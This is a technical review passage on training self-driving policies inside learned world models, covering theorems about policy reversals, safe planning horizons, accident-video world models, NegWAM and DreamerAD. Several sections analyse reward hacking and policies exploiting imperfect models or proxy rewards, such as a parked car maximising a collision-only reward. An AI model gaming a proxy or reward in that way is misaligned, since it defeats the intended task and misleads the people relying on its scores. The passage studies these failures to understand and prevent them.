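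The theorem rules out a coarse but harmless model whenever the policy's probabilities can vary freely, even over a small range. Such a model might give two policies the same value when one is better, and order all the others correctly. Training in it would miss some improvements but would never favour the worse policy.

### The gradient argument

Suppose a driving policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for braking at an amber light and one for overtaking a slow lorry. Raising the braking probability by one percentage point adds 0.03 to the policy's real value, and raising the overtaking probability by one point adds 0.01. In the learned model, the figures are 0.01 and 0.03. Both effects have the correct sign in the model, but their relative sizes are wrong. If the braking probability rises by one point and the overtaking probability falls by one point, the policy's real value rises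 by 0.02 but its value in the model falls by 0.02, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

The gradient of a value lists how strongly the value responds to each of the policy's probabilities. Unless the real gradient and the model's gradient point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. To rule out all such changes, a model would have to match the real relative effects of the probabilities at every policy in the open subset.

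In the remaining case, the gradients line up throughout the subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that the gradients line up for all policies, and then that a policy's value under one model must be a strictly increasing function of its value under the other. The two models therefore rank all policies in the same order, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that they are not equivalent.

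Considering only good policies doesn't remove the reversals, because the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best possible contains an open subset. The same is true of the set of almost deterministic policies and, by the same reasoning, of a small neighbourhood around an imitation-trained policy. Penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point therefore cannot remove the reversals, but it can keep them small, because policies that act almost alike usually have similar values.

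A real driving policy may fall outside the theorem. The proof assumes finitely many states and a policy that can adjust its probabilities in each state separately. A neural network that processes camera images has far fewer parameters than there are possible images, so changing its behaviour in one scene also changes it in others, and the set of policies it can represent may contain no open subset. But the local part of the argument requires only that the real and imagined values vary smoothly with the network's parameters. If some change to the parameters raises the real value and lowers the imagined one, the policies before and after a small step in that direction still form a reversed pair.

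### Reward hacking

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the world fixed and compares the true reward function with a proxy for it. The two are hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the true reward but lower under the proxy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the two rooms are worth 2 points. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no fixed cleaning plan scores higher than a plan that is actually better.

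The proxy that looked safe becomes hackable once the robot can behave randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic half the time and never cleans the bedroom has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. One that cleans only the attic has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 1, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any policy set containing an open subset, a proxy is always hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank the policies in the same order.

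The earlier proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues could not simply substitute them for the reward. Their more general proof covers both cases.

They also show that every case of exploitation can be recast as one of hacking. Suppose $\pi$ is really better than $\pi'$ but the learned model reverses them. For each combination of state and action, let a new reward be how often $\pi'$ visits it in the real world minus how often $\pi$ does, with later visits discounted. This reward is positive wherever $\pi'$ visits more often, so $\pi'$ earns more of it than $\pi$, and the reversal now comes from the reward rather than the model. The construction uses nothing about the learned model except this one reversal, so it doesn't turn a faulty simulator into a single faulty reward with the same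 overall effect.

The reverse translation, from a change in reward to a change in the transition model, can fail. Suppose the true reward is always higher for one action and the proxy is always higher for another, whatever the situation. Switching from the true reward to the proxy then reverses the ranking of a policy that always takes the first action and a policy that always takes the second. No change to the transition model can reverse that ranking, because the rewards don't depend on what happens next. Similarly, if a driving comfort score is computed from the planned path alone and doesn't penalize harsh braking, even a perfect forecast won't correct it.

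A policy that learns only in the real world has no learned model to exploit, but it can still exploit a reward that counts only collisions, because that reward is a proxy for good driving. A car that stays parked can earn the maximum. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected machine behaviour, similarly distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their training environment.

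The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, subject to a minor condition that Bhamidipaty and colleagues later added. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for world models. Their counterexample has three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no interesting safe model exists, but no exploitable one does either. Whether finite sets of policies generally allow safe but imperfect models remains open.

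### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore call two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if the difference between the two policies exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both models. They then work out how far ahead a policy can plan before reversals of that size become possible.

The answer depends on the model's worst one-step error, $\delta$. For a given state and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that reality and the model assign to any event at the next step. $\delta$ is the maximum of this error over all states and actions. The length of the task is measured by the effective horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible as long as $h$ is at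 most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof uses the simulation lemma, a result from 2002 that limits how far an inaccurate model can misjudge a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found its sharpest form by tracking how much probability the two models still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. In the worst case, everything outside the overlap earns the full reward in one model and nothing in the other. The value of any policy can then differ between the models by at most

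$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ in both models requires the errors in the two policies' values to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, the formula reduces to $H=1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Planning six steps ahead then requires an error $\delta$ of at most 0.04, and an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps.

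| Worst one-step error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 32 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.04 | 6 steps | 2.2 steps |
| 0.25 | 3 steps | 1.3 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps | 1.1 steps |

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an example to show that the formula can't be improved, and it also shows that a tolerance of 1 is generous. In driving terms, suppose a car earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. One manoeuvre is safe, another causes a crash 4% of the time at each step, and the learned model swaps the two. Over a horizon of six steps, always choosing the safe manoeuvre is worth 6 and always choosing the risky one is worth 5. The model reverses these values, but the error counts as tolerable because the difference is exactly 1. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 would require an error of at most 0.0034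 for the same six-step horizon.

### Applying the bound to driving

Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not apply their formula to driving, so the following is an inference. Because $\delta$ is a maximum, a large error on a single unsafe action makes it large even if the model is accurate in ordinary traffic. If the car is about to hit a pedestrian and the model predicts with certainty that the pedestrian will vanish, the real and predicted futures have nothing in common, so $\delta$ is 1. The guarantee then covers two steps at a tolerance of 1. With half-second steps like AD-R1's, that is one second, while a car braking at 7 m/s² needs two seconds to stop from 50 km/h. A one-second plan is too short to show whether braking now would prevent the crash.

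Training the world model on failures could lower its error in such cases, but a small $\delta$ would still be hard to reach. An occupancy grid like AD-R1's has 640,000 voxels. If the model makes a single forecast and gets one voxel wrong, it has predicted a different state from the real one, and $\delta$ is again 1 even if the mistake doesn't affect the reward. The guarantee therefore fails for harmless errors as well as dangerous ones, so a model without it isn't necessarily unsafe.

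The small examples in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' paper show how loose the bound can be. In a world with three states and a horizon of 10, a model with $\delta=0.81$ allowed reversals of up to 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another model had a smaller error, $\delta=0.64$, but allowed reversals of up to 4.35. The possible size of a reversal depends on where the errors lie as well as how large the worst one is.

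Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the learned model has a real value at most $2B$ below the true optimum. With six steps and an error of 0.04, the policy loses at most 2 points out of a possible 6. With an error of 1, the bound is 10 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the 6 points possible.

These formulas also discount future rewards instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. With an effective horizon of six, a third of the total weight still falls on rewards after the sixth step, whereas AD-R1 sums over six predicted grids and stops. Lobel and Parr also give a bound for a fixed number of undiscounted steps. Using it in the argument above raises the permitted error for six steps from 0.04 to about 0.073, or 0.052 if all six come after the present moment, as in AD-R1. This somewhat looser limit still applies to the worst state and action.

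### From possible to likely reversals

A reversed pair does no harm if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and the same is true of exploiting an imperfect world model. They cite experiments by other researchers in which training on hand-built flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In driving, PDMS fell when Yan and colleagues refined a policy with an optimistic world model, which suggests that such errors can matter in practice.

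Early success does not rule out exploitation. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true and proxy rewards first rose together, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A policy that improves after brief training in a world model could still get worse with more training, so it needs repeated tests outside the model.

Another response is to look for the worst errors while building the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as a game in which an opponent searches for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most, and the model is trained to reduce that difference. In driving, the real value of such a policy is hard to measure, because the policies that expose the worst errors may be ones that crash, and nobody can safely test those on a road.

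## Learning from accident videos and from near-expert failures

Two papers from November 2026 describe ways to train on failures without staging crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* presents a video world model trained partly on dashcam footage of real accidents. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NegWAM, which pushes the policy away from paths that lie close to the human driver's but that a rule-based evaluator marks as failures. NegWAM uses no imagined reward.

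### Dashcam crashes as training data

The accident footage comes from MM-AU, a collection of 11,727 dashcam videos. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered them from earlier data sets and sites such as YouTube and Bilibili, as they describe in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined MM-AU with nuScenes to train what they call a neutral world model. After filtering, MM-AU supplied 6,194 clips with a crash and 1,745 from the calm early part of the same videos, while nuScenes supplied 7,700 clips of ordinary driving. Few clips show turns, so the team used each turning clip five times. Crashes then made up 41% of the training samples, about twice the share of synthetic failures in AD-R1's training.

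The model is built on Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that turns a still image into a short video. It takes one front-camera image and a planned path, reduced to four positions, and generates 25 frames covering about four seconds. The team first trains the model on driving footage, then freezes it and trains an added branch that makes the video follow the planned path. This branch can also take boxes showing where other road users will be, but the team leaves them out when testing whether the model predicts a crash.

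The standard training loss gives every part of the picture the same weight, so a distant pedestrian counts for much less than the road and sky. The second stage therefore multiplies the error at each location by

$$W = 1 + q\,\bar A,$$

where $\bar A$ is large inside the boxes around road users, and $q$ is 1 if boxes are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. The background keeps a weight of 1. Both stages together took 1,496 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s.

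In AD-R1's synthetic clips, other drivers never react and cars pass through each other. Real footage avoids this problem, but dashcam videos carry no record of the car's motion. The team therefore estimated each path from the images, and an error in the path teaches the model a wrong link between plan and outcome. MM-AU's labels also contain mistakes. In one video, a motorcycle keeps moving for 46 frames after the labelled end of the accident, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety data sets.

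The coverage is also uneven. By Fang and colleagues' count, 86% of the videos show sunny weather, 9% show highways and only 57 videos show fog. The neutral world model uses a single front camera, so it can't predict a collision with a car that approaches from outside the camera's view. Each video shows only the path that ended in a crash, not what would have happened if the driver had braked.

### Half a second before impact

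The team compared the neutral world model with Vista and GEM, another video world model for driving, on 100 MM-AU scenes in which the dashcam car crashes. Each model started predictions at four different times before the impact, using the current image and the car's recorded path. People who didn't know which model had made each video then marked whether it showed a collision.

| World model | Collisions imagined 0.5 s before a real crash | Collisions imagined on collision-free MM-AU clips | Collisions imagined on nuScenes clips |
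|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM most often missed a crash because the imagined car left its planned path, for example by slowing down. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or the scene froze. Together, these errors account for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. Vanishing road users, like the pedestrian in the earlier example, were less common.

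The 86% is the neutral world model's best result, and it predicted fewer of the crashes from earlier starting points. A reward for a four-second plan depends on those harder cases, because the collision may come only at the end of the plan.

The recorded path may also reveal the crash. At about six frames per second, the four positions the model receives are from roughly 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the prediction starts. If it starts 0.5 seconds before impact, all four show where the car went after it crashed. A car that suddenly stops or veers sideways has probably hit something, and a model trained on thousands of crash clips could learn to recognise this. Vista and GEM received the same positions but had much less opportunity to learn the connection. A policy's plan contains no such clue because it doesn't include the effects of an impact.

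### An 8% false-alarm rate in a reward

The 8% is 4 of 50 clips, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. The clips also come from stretches of video without a collision, mostly well before anything goes wrong, so they are a weak test of near misses, where a model trained on crashes seems most likely to raise false alarms.

Even a low rate produces many false alarms if real collisions are rare. Let $c$ be the share of plans that really collide, $r$ the share of those that the model detects and $f$ the share of safe plans for which it wrongly predicts a collision. The share of predicted collisions that are real is

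$$\frac{c\,r}{c\,r+(1-c)\,f}.$$

The table uses $r=0.86$ throughout, which is optimistic for crashes more than half a second away.

| Share of plans that really collide | Predicted collisions that are real, if $f=8\%$ | Predicted collisions that are real, if $f=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 91% |
| 1.8% | 16% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 7.9% |

If 1.8% of plans collide, a false-alarm rate of 8% would make about five in six predicted collisions false. That share grows as the policy improves and fewer plans collide. Vista raises fewer false alarms, but it detects so few crashes that only 8% of its predicted collisions would be real at the same collision rate.

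Suppose GRPO uses a simple collision flag and samples eight plans, all of them safe. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of about 8% per plan, 49% of such groups contain at least one. If only one plan is flagged, it gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being safe. At a collision rate of 1.8%, only 13.5% of groups would contain a real collision, so most of the updates would come from the model's mistakes. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the share of all-safe groups affected to about 8%.

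As with other reward errors, random false alarms would mostly slow training, but those tied to one kind of plan would accumulate and bias the policy. If the model tends to predict a crash whenever the car passes a cyclist at a normal distance, for example, the policy will become too cautious. A false alarm that affects every plan in a scene equally cancels out when the plans are compared.

Fewer false alarms do not guarantee fewer crashes. In *Jev with Foresight*, the car that relied on the learned world model collided in 2.8% of replayed episodes, compared with 1.8% for the constant-velocity baseline, which raised more false alarms. The difference is small. In 10 episodes only the car using the world model crashed, and in 5 only the baseline did.

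### Turning the video into a score

A reward needs an automatic way to detect collisions. The Wisconsin–Madison team runs an object detector on every generated frame and uses the bottom edge of each box to estimate where the road user stands. On flat ground, the distance ahead is

$$z=\frac{g_0}{v-v_h},$$

where $v$ is the height of the box's bottom edge in the image, measured downwards, $v_h$ is the height of the horizon, and $g_0$ is a constant for the camera. From this position the reward function estimates the clearance around the car. It treats anything within 0.5 metres as a collision and anything within 1 metre as a warning. The full reward resembles PDMS:

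$$R=S\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,P+2\,C}{12}.$$

The safety factor $S$ is 1 if nothing comes within 0.5 metres. Otherwise it is the time in seconds of the first approach that close, divided by 8, so a collision after two seconds cuts the reward to a quarter. TTC is the time of the first warning divided by four seconds, capped at 1. $P$ is progress and $C$ is comfort. Unlike AD-R1's reward, this one distinguishes early collisions from late ones and close passes from wide ones. But it treats a pass at 0.4 metres as a collision, so its false-alarm rate may differ from the 8% that human viewers found.

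A single error can distort the progress term $P$ for every candidate plan. The model first imagines a video of the car continuing as it is now. If that video triggers a warning, $P$ rewards slow driving for all the plans; otherwise it rewards distance. A false alarm on an empty road would therefore give a car that barely moves almost the full progress reward and a car at normal speed almost none. GRPO can't cancel this error because the error changes the ranking of the plans.

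*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses this reward to choose between finished plans and does not report training any policy with it. The test covered 200 NAVSIM scenes where one of two policies scored above 90 and the other below 20. Choosing with the neutral world model gave an average PDMS of 78.3, compared with 63.7 for Vista and 95.9 for a perfect choice. These averages imply that the neutral world model picked the better plan in about four scenes out of five, and Vista in about three out of five.

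The team also recorded a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy in six trials. Before the dummy began to cross, the right action was to keep driving, which Vista chose in all 30 test frames and the neutral world model in 27. The neutral model's three errors all came in the last frame before the dummy moved, when early braking did little harm. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model chose to brake in all 30 frames and Vista in only 9. The van approached at only about 2 to 4 metres per second, so the trials are weak evidence about faster traffic.

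Training a policy this way would also take a lot of computation. Generating one video takes about 23 seconds on a single processor, so generating videos of eight plans for each of NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes would take about 5,300 processor-hours per pass. AD-R1's whole refinement took about 190 processor-hours, though on different hardware. As with ReSim, it is therefore unknown how reliable the reward would remain if a policy trained against it.

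### Failures within a metre of the human path

NegWAM is a world-action model, a single network that predicts both the coming scene and the car's path. It follows the design of *DriveWAM*, which Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built from a pretrained video generator. The network first generates a compressed video of the near future, then produces a path that fits it. It learns both steps by copying recordings, and no reward is computed from the imagined future.

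Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the policy's own samples could supply failures. Eight paths for the same scene differed from each other by only 2 centimetres on average, which would leave GRPO almost nothing to compare. They turned to a library of 16,384 paths from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) and searched it for each training scene:

1. They kept library paths whose average distance from the human path was less than 1.0 metre over four seconds.
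2. They scored these paths with NAVSIM's evaluator while other traffic followed its recording, and kept those with an EPDMS of zero.
3. During training, they dropped paths closer than 0.3 metres to the human path and drew up to 16 of the rest at random for each update.

The remaining paths are called near-expert negatives, and 85.8% of training samples have at least one. Their median distance from the human path is 0.80 metres. Each path's distance is an average along its length, so a car that drifts steadily sideways with an average of 0.80 metres ends about 1.4 metres off. A 2-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.75 metres on each side, so a drift of that size can easily take it off the road or into something.

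Cao and colleagues describe a scoring method that gives a path zero only if it completely fails one of the multiplicative checks. A path that only knocks over one traffic cone is therefore not treated as a negative, but a path that puts a wheel over the kerb gets zero, the same score as one that hits a pedestrian.

*DriveDPO* (2025) had already trained a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected paths, using unsafe paths close to the human driver's as the rejected ones. The resulting policy was safer than one trained with a simpler choice of rejected paths.

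### The two training objectives

NegWAM keeps its original imitation loss and adds two terms. The first is a repulsion loss. Let $a_k$ be the average distance between negative $k$ and the human path, and $d_k$ the average distance between the same negative and the path that the policy predicts. The loss for that negative is

$$\ell_k=\max(0,\ \alpha\,a_k-d_k),\qquad \alpha=0.9.$$

If a negative example is 0.80 metres from the human path, the loss applies only to predictions within 0.72 metres of that example. A prediction halfway between the two gets a loss of 0.32. The human path gets none, so the new term doesn't work against imitation there. By the triangle inequality, this negative example also has no effect on any prediction within 8 centimetres of the human path.

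The policy generates its path by removing noise, and its estimates from very noisy inputs are unreliable. Training therefore multiplies the repulsion loss by $1-t$, where $t$ is the noise level, and averages it over the negatives. Each distance is also an average over the predicted path's eight points, so the loss pushes all eight away from the negative equally hard, even if only the last one leaves the road.

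The second term teaches the network to tell whether a path suits the scene. The network receives the human path and the negatives as additional inputs. Each of them can draw on the current camera image but not on the future or on the other paths. A small added component turns each path into a score, $s^+$ for the human path and $s_k^-$ for negative $k$, and training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k^-/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

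With one negative that scores the same as the human path, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the human path scores 0.1 higher, and to 0.05 if it scores 0.3 higher. The scores are never used for driving, and the added component is discarded after training, but training with this loss also updates the layers that produce the plan.

The comparison contains no safe paths from the library, so the network could reduce the loss partly by learning to distinguish human recordings from library paths, regardless of the scene. Zhang and colleagues show that three example paths each score highest in the scene they came from. These scenes are in three different cities, so the example does not show whether the score separates safe from unsafe paths on the same street.

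Together, the two terms added only 8 processor-hours of training. They barely change path-planning time, which is about 0.9 seconds.

### Better at staying on the road

On navhard, the two-stage test, NegWAM has an EPDMS of 40.4. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions from the same starting network.

| Training | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 37.7 |
| More imitation | 38.2 |
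| More imitation with repulsion | 39.1 |
| More imitation with the compatibility term | 38.8 |
| More imitation with both | 40.4 |

The negatives add 2.2 points over the same amount of further imitation. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the benchmark has no separate validation set and Zhang and colleagues compared settings on navhard itself. Six nearby settings scored between 39.0 and 39.8, still above the 38.2 without negatives. BeyondDrive, an earlier method that also repels the policy from failures, scored 38.8 when Zhang and colleagues applied it to the same kind of network. Some planners score far higher with a separate network that rates candidate paths. DriveFuture, for example, reaches 55.5.

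On navtest, NegWAM scores 93.3, compared with 92.2 for DriveWAM and 92.9 for BeyondDrive. Human drivers score 90.3 in SimWAM's results but 97.9 under the corrected scoring used here, so NegWAM still scores below human drivers.

The subscores show where the gains come from.

| Test | No at-fault collision: DriveWAM | No at-fault collision: NegWAM | Drivable area: DriveWAM | Drivable area: NegWAM |
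|---|---|---|---|---|
| navhard, first stage | 96.8 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| navhard, second stage | 79.5 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| navtest | 98.4 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 98.4 |

NegWAM leaves the road less often but does not avoid collisions any better, probably because most failures within a metre of a human path involve the edge of the road. Zhang and colleagues don't break the negatives down by type, however.

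Results from another simulator fit this explanation. *HUGSIM* (2024) reconstructs real streets as 3D scenes, renders new camera images as the car moves, and also counts collisions with buildings and fences. Its HD-Score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), which tests another planner in HUGSIM, the easy level adds no vehicles to the recorded scene, and the medium level usually adds one moving at constant speed. The hard level includes some vehicles that attack the car, and the extreme level relies on them.

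| Level | Scenarios | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 157 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 96 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 103 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Average of the four levels | – | 27.2 | 30.6 |
| Average weighted by scenarios | 436 | 24.1 | 26.4 |

The improvement from 27.2 to 30.6 comes entirely from the scenes without added traffic. At the other three levels, NegWAM scores slightly lower than DriveWAM. These totals weight the four levels equally, although most scenarios are not easy. For older planners in the same table, such as UniAD, the totals match averages weighted by the number of scenarios at each level. With that weighting, NegWAM's 26.4 is lower than UniAD's 28.9, and *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports 30.1 for its own planner.

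### The evaluator's assumptions

NegWAM's policy never trains against a live score, so it can't learn to exploit errors in the evaluator as it could exploit errors in a world model. But the evaluator still determines what counts as a failure in the training labels. Because those labels come from nearly the same formula as the NAVSIM tests, HUGSIM is the more independent check.

The evaluator also assumes that other road users don't react. In *SimScale*, simulated training data with reactive traffic gave navhard scores 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than data with replayed traffic, even though there was less of it. The assumption should do less harm for NegWAM, because its negatives stay within a metre of the human path on average, and other drivers would often have behaved much as they did in the recording.

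Because the negatives stay so close to the human path, the policy can learn only a limited amount from them. Zhang and colleagues show one failure in which the human driver overtakes a stopped car on the left. NegWAM drives straight on and hits the car, while DriveWAM slows down behind it. A path into the back of the stopped car is probably more than a metre from the overtaking path on average. If so, the negatives for a scene like this would never have included it, and neither new objective would have discouraged it.

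## DreamerAD: step-by-step rewards inside a latent video model

DreamerAD computes an imagined reward from the latent features of a video model, without producing any images. A second network takes the predicted latents and estimates how a planned path would score on NAVSIM's driving checks at each half-second, up to four seconds ahead. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese carmaker Chang'an released it in March 2026. They used reinforcement learning to raise a policy's EPDMS from 85.1 to 87.7.

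DreamerAD trained its reward network on labels from NAVSIM's scorer, so the policy trained on an approximation of the formula later used to grade it. DreamerAD also restricted training to paths that end near where the human driver's path ended, because the video model becomes unreliable further away.

### From 100 sampling steps to one

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had trained the underlying video model, the 2.5-billion-parameter Epona, on front-camera recordings from two public data sets, nuPlan and nuScenes. It summarises the recent frames and the car's motion, then uses this summary both to predict the next frame for a given movement and to plan a path. The small network that plans the path is the policy that DreamerAD refines. Learning to predict video improved Epona's planning. When Zhang and colleagues left out video prediction, its PDMS fell from 86.2 to 78.1.

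Each predicted frame starts as random numbers in the compressed latent space. The network predicts a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction the numbers should change to become a realistic frame, and the program updates them in small steps. With 100 steps, one frame takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. DreamerAD's frames are half a second apart, so a four-second plan needs eight frames, or 16 seconds of computation. Scoring eight plans for each of NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes would take about 3,700 processor-hours.

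Taking one large step instead is inaccurate if the velocity changes along the way. *DreamerAD* therefore gives the network the step length $d$ as an extra input and trains each long step to match two steps half as long. For latents $x_t$ at stage $t$ of the process, the network $\phi$ first computes

$$v_1=\phi\big(x_t,\,t,\,\tfrac d2\big),\qquad v_2=\phi\big(x_t+\tfrac d2 v_1,\ t+\tfrac d2,\ \tfrac d2\big),$$

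and the target for the full step is the average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$. Suppose one latent value starts at 0, with a velocity of 2 at the start and 4 at the halfway point. Two half-steps move it by 1 and then by 2, so it ends at 3. A single step at the initial velocity would end at 2, but a network trained on the average predicts a velocity of 3 and reaches the right value at once. Only the shortest steps learn from real frames. Longer ones learn from shorter ones, so they can inherit their errors.

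One step takes 0.03 seconds per frame, which would cut the 3,700 processor-hours to about 55. The policy scored about the same with one step (an EPDMS of 87.7) as with four (87.8) or 16 (87.7). Without this special training, one-step forecasts produced blurred frames and the policy scored 86.4.

That is still 1.3 points above the starting policy, so half of the total gain remained even with poor forecasts. One likely reason is that the reward network also receives the real frames and the planned path. It could often recognise a bad plan from these alone, such as a path that runs into a parked car already in view. The ablations do not include a reward network without the predicted latents, so they do not show how much the imagined future contributes.

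Faster forecasts also made reinforcement learning a small part of the total computation. On 32 Nvidia H20 processors, adapting Epona to half-second intervals took about a day, training the one-step version took three days, and training the reward network took about a week. Reinforcement learning took eight hours.

### Eight scores at eight moments

To score the first $t$ half-seconds of a path, the reward network receives that part of the path, the latents of the current frame and the three before it, and the predicted latents up to that moment. It outputs eight scores. Four concern safety: at-fault collisions, staying on drivable ground, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The other four cover progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. A four-second path has eight half-second steps, so it gets 64 scores.

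Each score covers everything that has happened up to that moment. If the car hits something after 1.2 seconds, the collision score should be close to zero at 1.5 seconds and at every later moment.

Write $p_i^t$ for the safety scores at moment $t$ and $q_j^t$ for the others, all between 0 and 1. The reward for the path is

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{8} w_t\Big[\sum_{i\in\text{safety}} w_i\log p_i^t+\log\sum_{j\in\text{task}} w_j\,q_j^t\Big],$$

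where the $w$'s are weights. A safety score near 1 adds almost nothing, since $\log 0.99=-0.01$. A score of 0.01 adds −4.6 if its weight is 1. By comparison, suppose the task scores have NAVSIM's relative weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 each for lane keeping and comfort. A car that makes no progress but does everything else perfectly gets a combined task score of 9/14, and its logarithm is −0.44. An almost certain collision therefore costs about ten times as much as not moving at all.

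The logarithm can change which of two plans scores higher because the reward adds up the results from eight moments. At any single moment the ranking stays the same, since a larger number always has a larger logarithm. In the table, every safety weight is 1 and every moment's weight is 1/8. Each safety score is 0.99, except that the collision score is 0.01 once the car has crashed. The combined task score is 0.95 for a fast plan and 0.80 for a slow one.

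| Plan | Average score without the logarithm | Reward with the logarithm | GRPO advantage with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.75 |
| Slow and safe | 0.77 | −0.26 | 0.63 |
| Fast, collides after 3.8 s | 0.80 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| Fast, collides after 1.2 s | 0.24 | −3.54 | −1.71 |

The plan that crashes after 3.8 seconds drives well at seven of the eight moments, so without the logarithm it beats the slow, safe plan. The logarithm gives its one very low score enough weight to put it behind both safe plans.

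GRPO nevertheless gives the late crash a positive advantage, because the early crash greatly lowers the group's mean. Without the early crash in the group, the late crash would have an advantage of −1.35. Larger weights for later moments would reduce this problem but would also make the reward less sensitive to how early a crash happens.

The penalty also depends on how confident the network is. A collision score of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, and a score of 0.001 gives 6.9. Both plans will almost certainly crash, yet their rewards differ far more than those of the fast and slow safe plans. In a group with several crashes, the network's confidence can therefore account for much of the variation in reward.

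*DreamerAD* presents the half-second scores as a solution to the credit assignment problem. The scores let the reward distinguish early failures from late ones, but the formula adds them into one number and GRPO gives the whole path a single advantage, so the update doesn't target the part of the path that went wrong. The policy scored 87.7 with the stepwise reward network and 87.0 without it. The version without it presumably used a single score for the whole path.

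### A learned copy of the evaluation metric

To label the training paths, the team started with a library of 8,192 trajectories. For each scene, they kept those that end near the human driver's endpoint, sorted them by how far to the side they end, and chose 256 at even intervals. NAVSIM's rule-based scorer then graded each path at all eight moments while other road users moved as recorded. The full training set has about 26 million labelled paths. The policy still reached 87.5 with a fifth of the data.

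These labels give DreamerAD an advantage over AD-R1, which applies no collision penalty if a pedestrian vanishes from the forecast. DreamerAD's reward network can still learn to give a low collision score in that case, because the pedestrian is visible in the real frames and the label records the collision. The labels also record brief contacts that occur between two predicted frames, since NAVSIM's simulation uses shorter time steps.

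But the scorer uses the recorded future, not the one the video model predicts. Suppose a policy cuts in front of a van, and the video model predicts that the van brakes in time. The recorded van does not brake, so the scorer may label the maneuver a collision. The reward network then learns to predict a crash from a forecast that shows none. This reward would therefore not account for other drivers' reactions even if the video model predicted them perfectly.

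The higher EPDMS is therefore weak evidence of safer driving in general. In both the reward and the test, traffic never reacts, hits from behind do not count against the car, and nothing after four seconds is scored. If the policy learned to brake sharply in front of a following car, both could fail to penalize this. Results from another simulator would be more informative, but *DreamerAD* reports driving results only from the two versions of NAVSIM.

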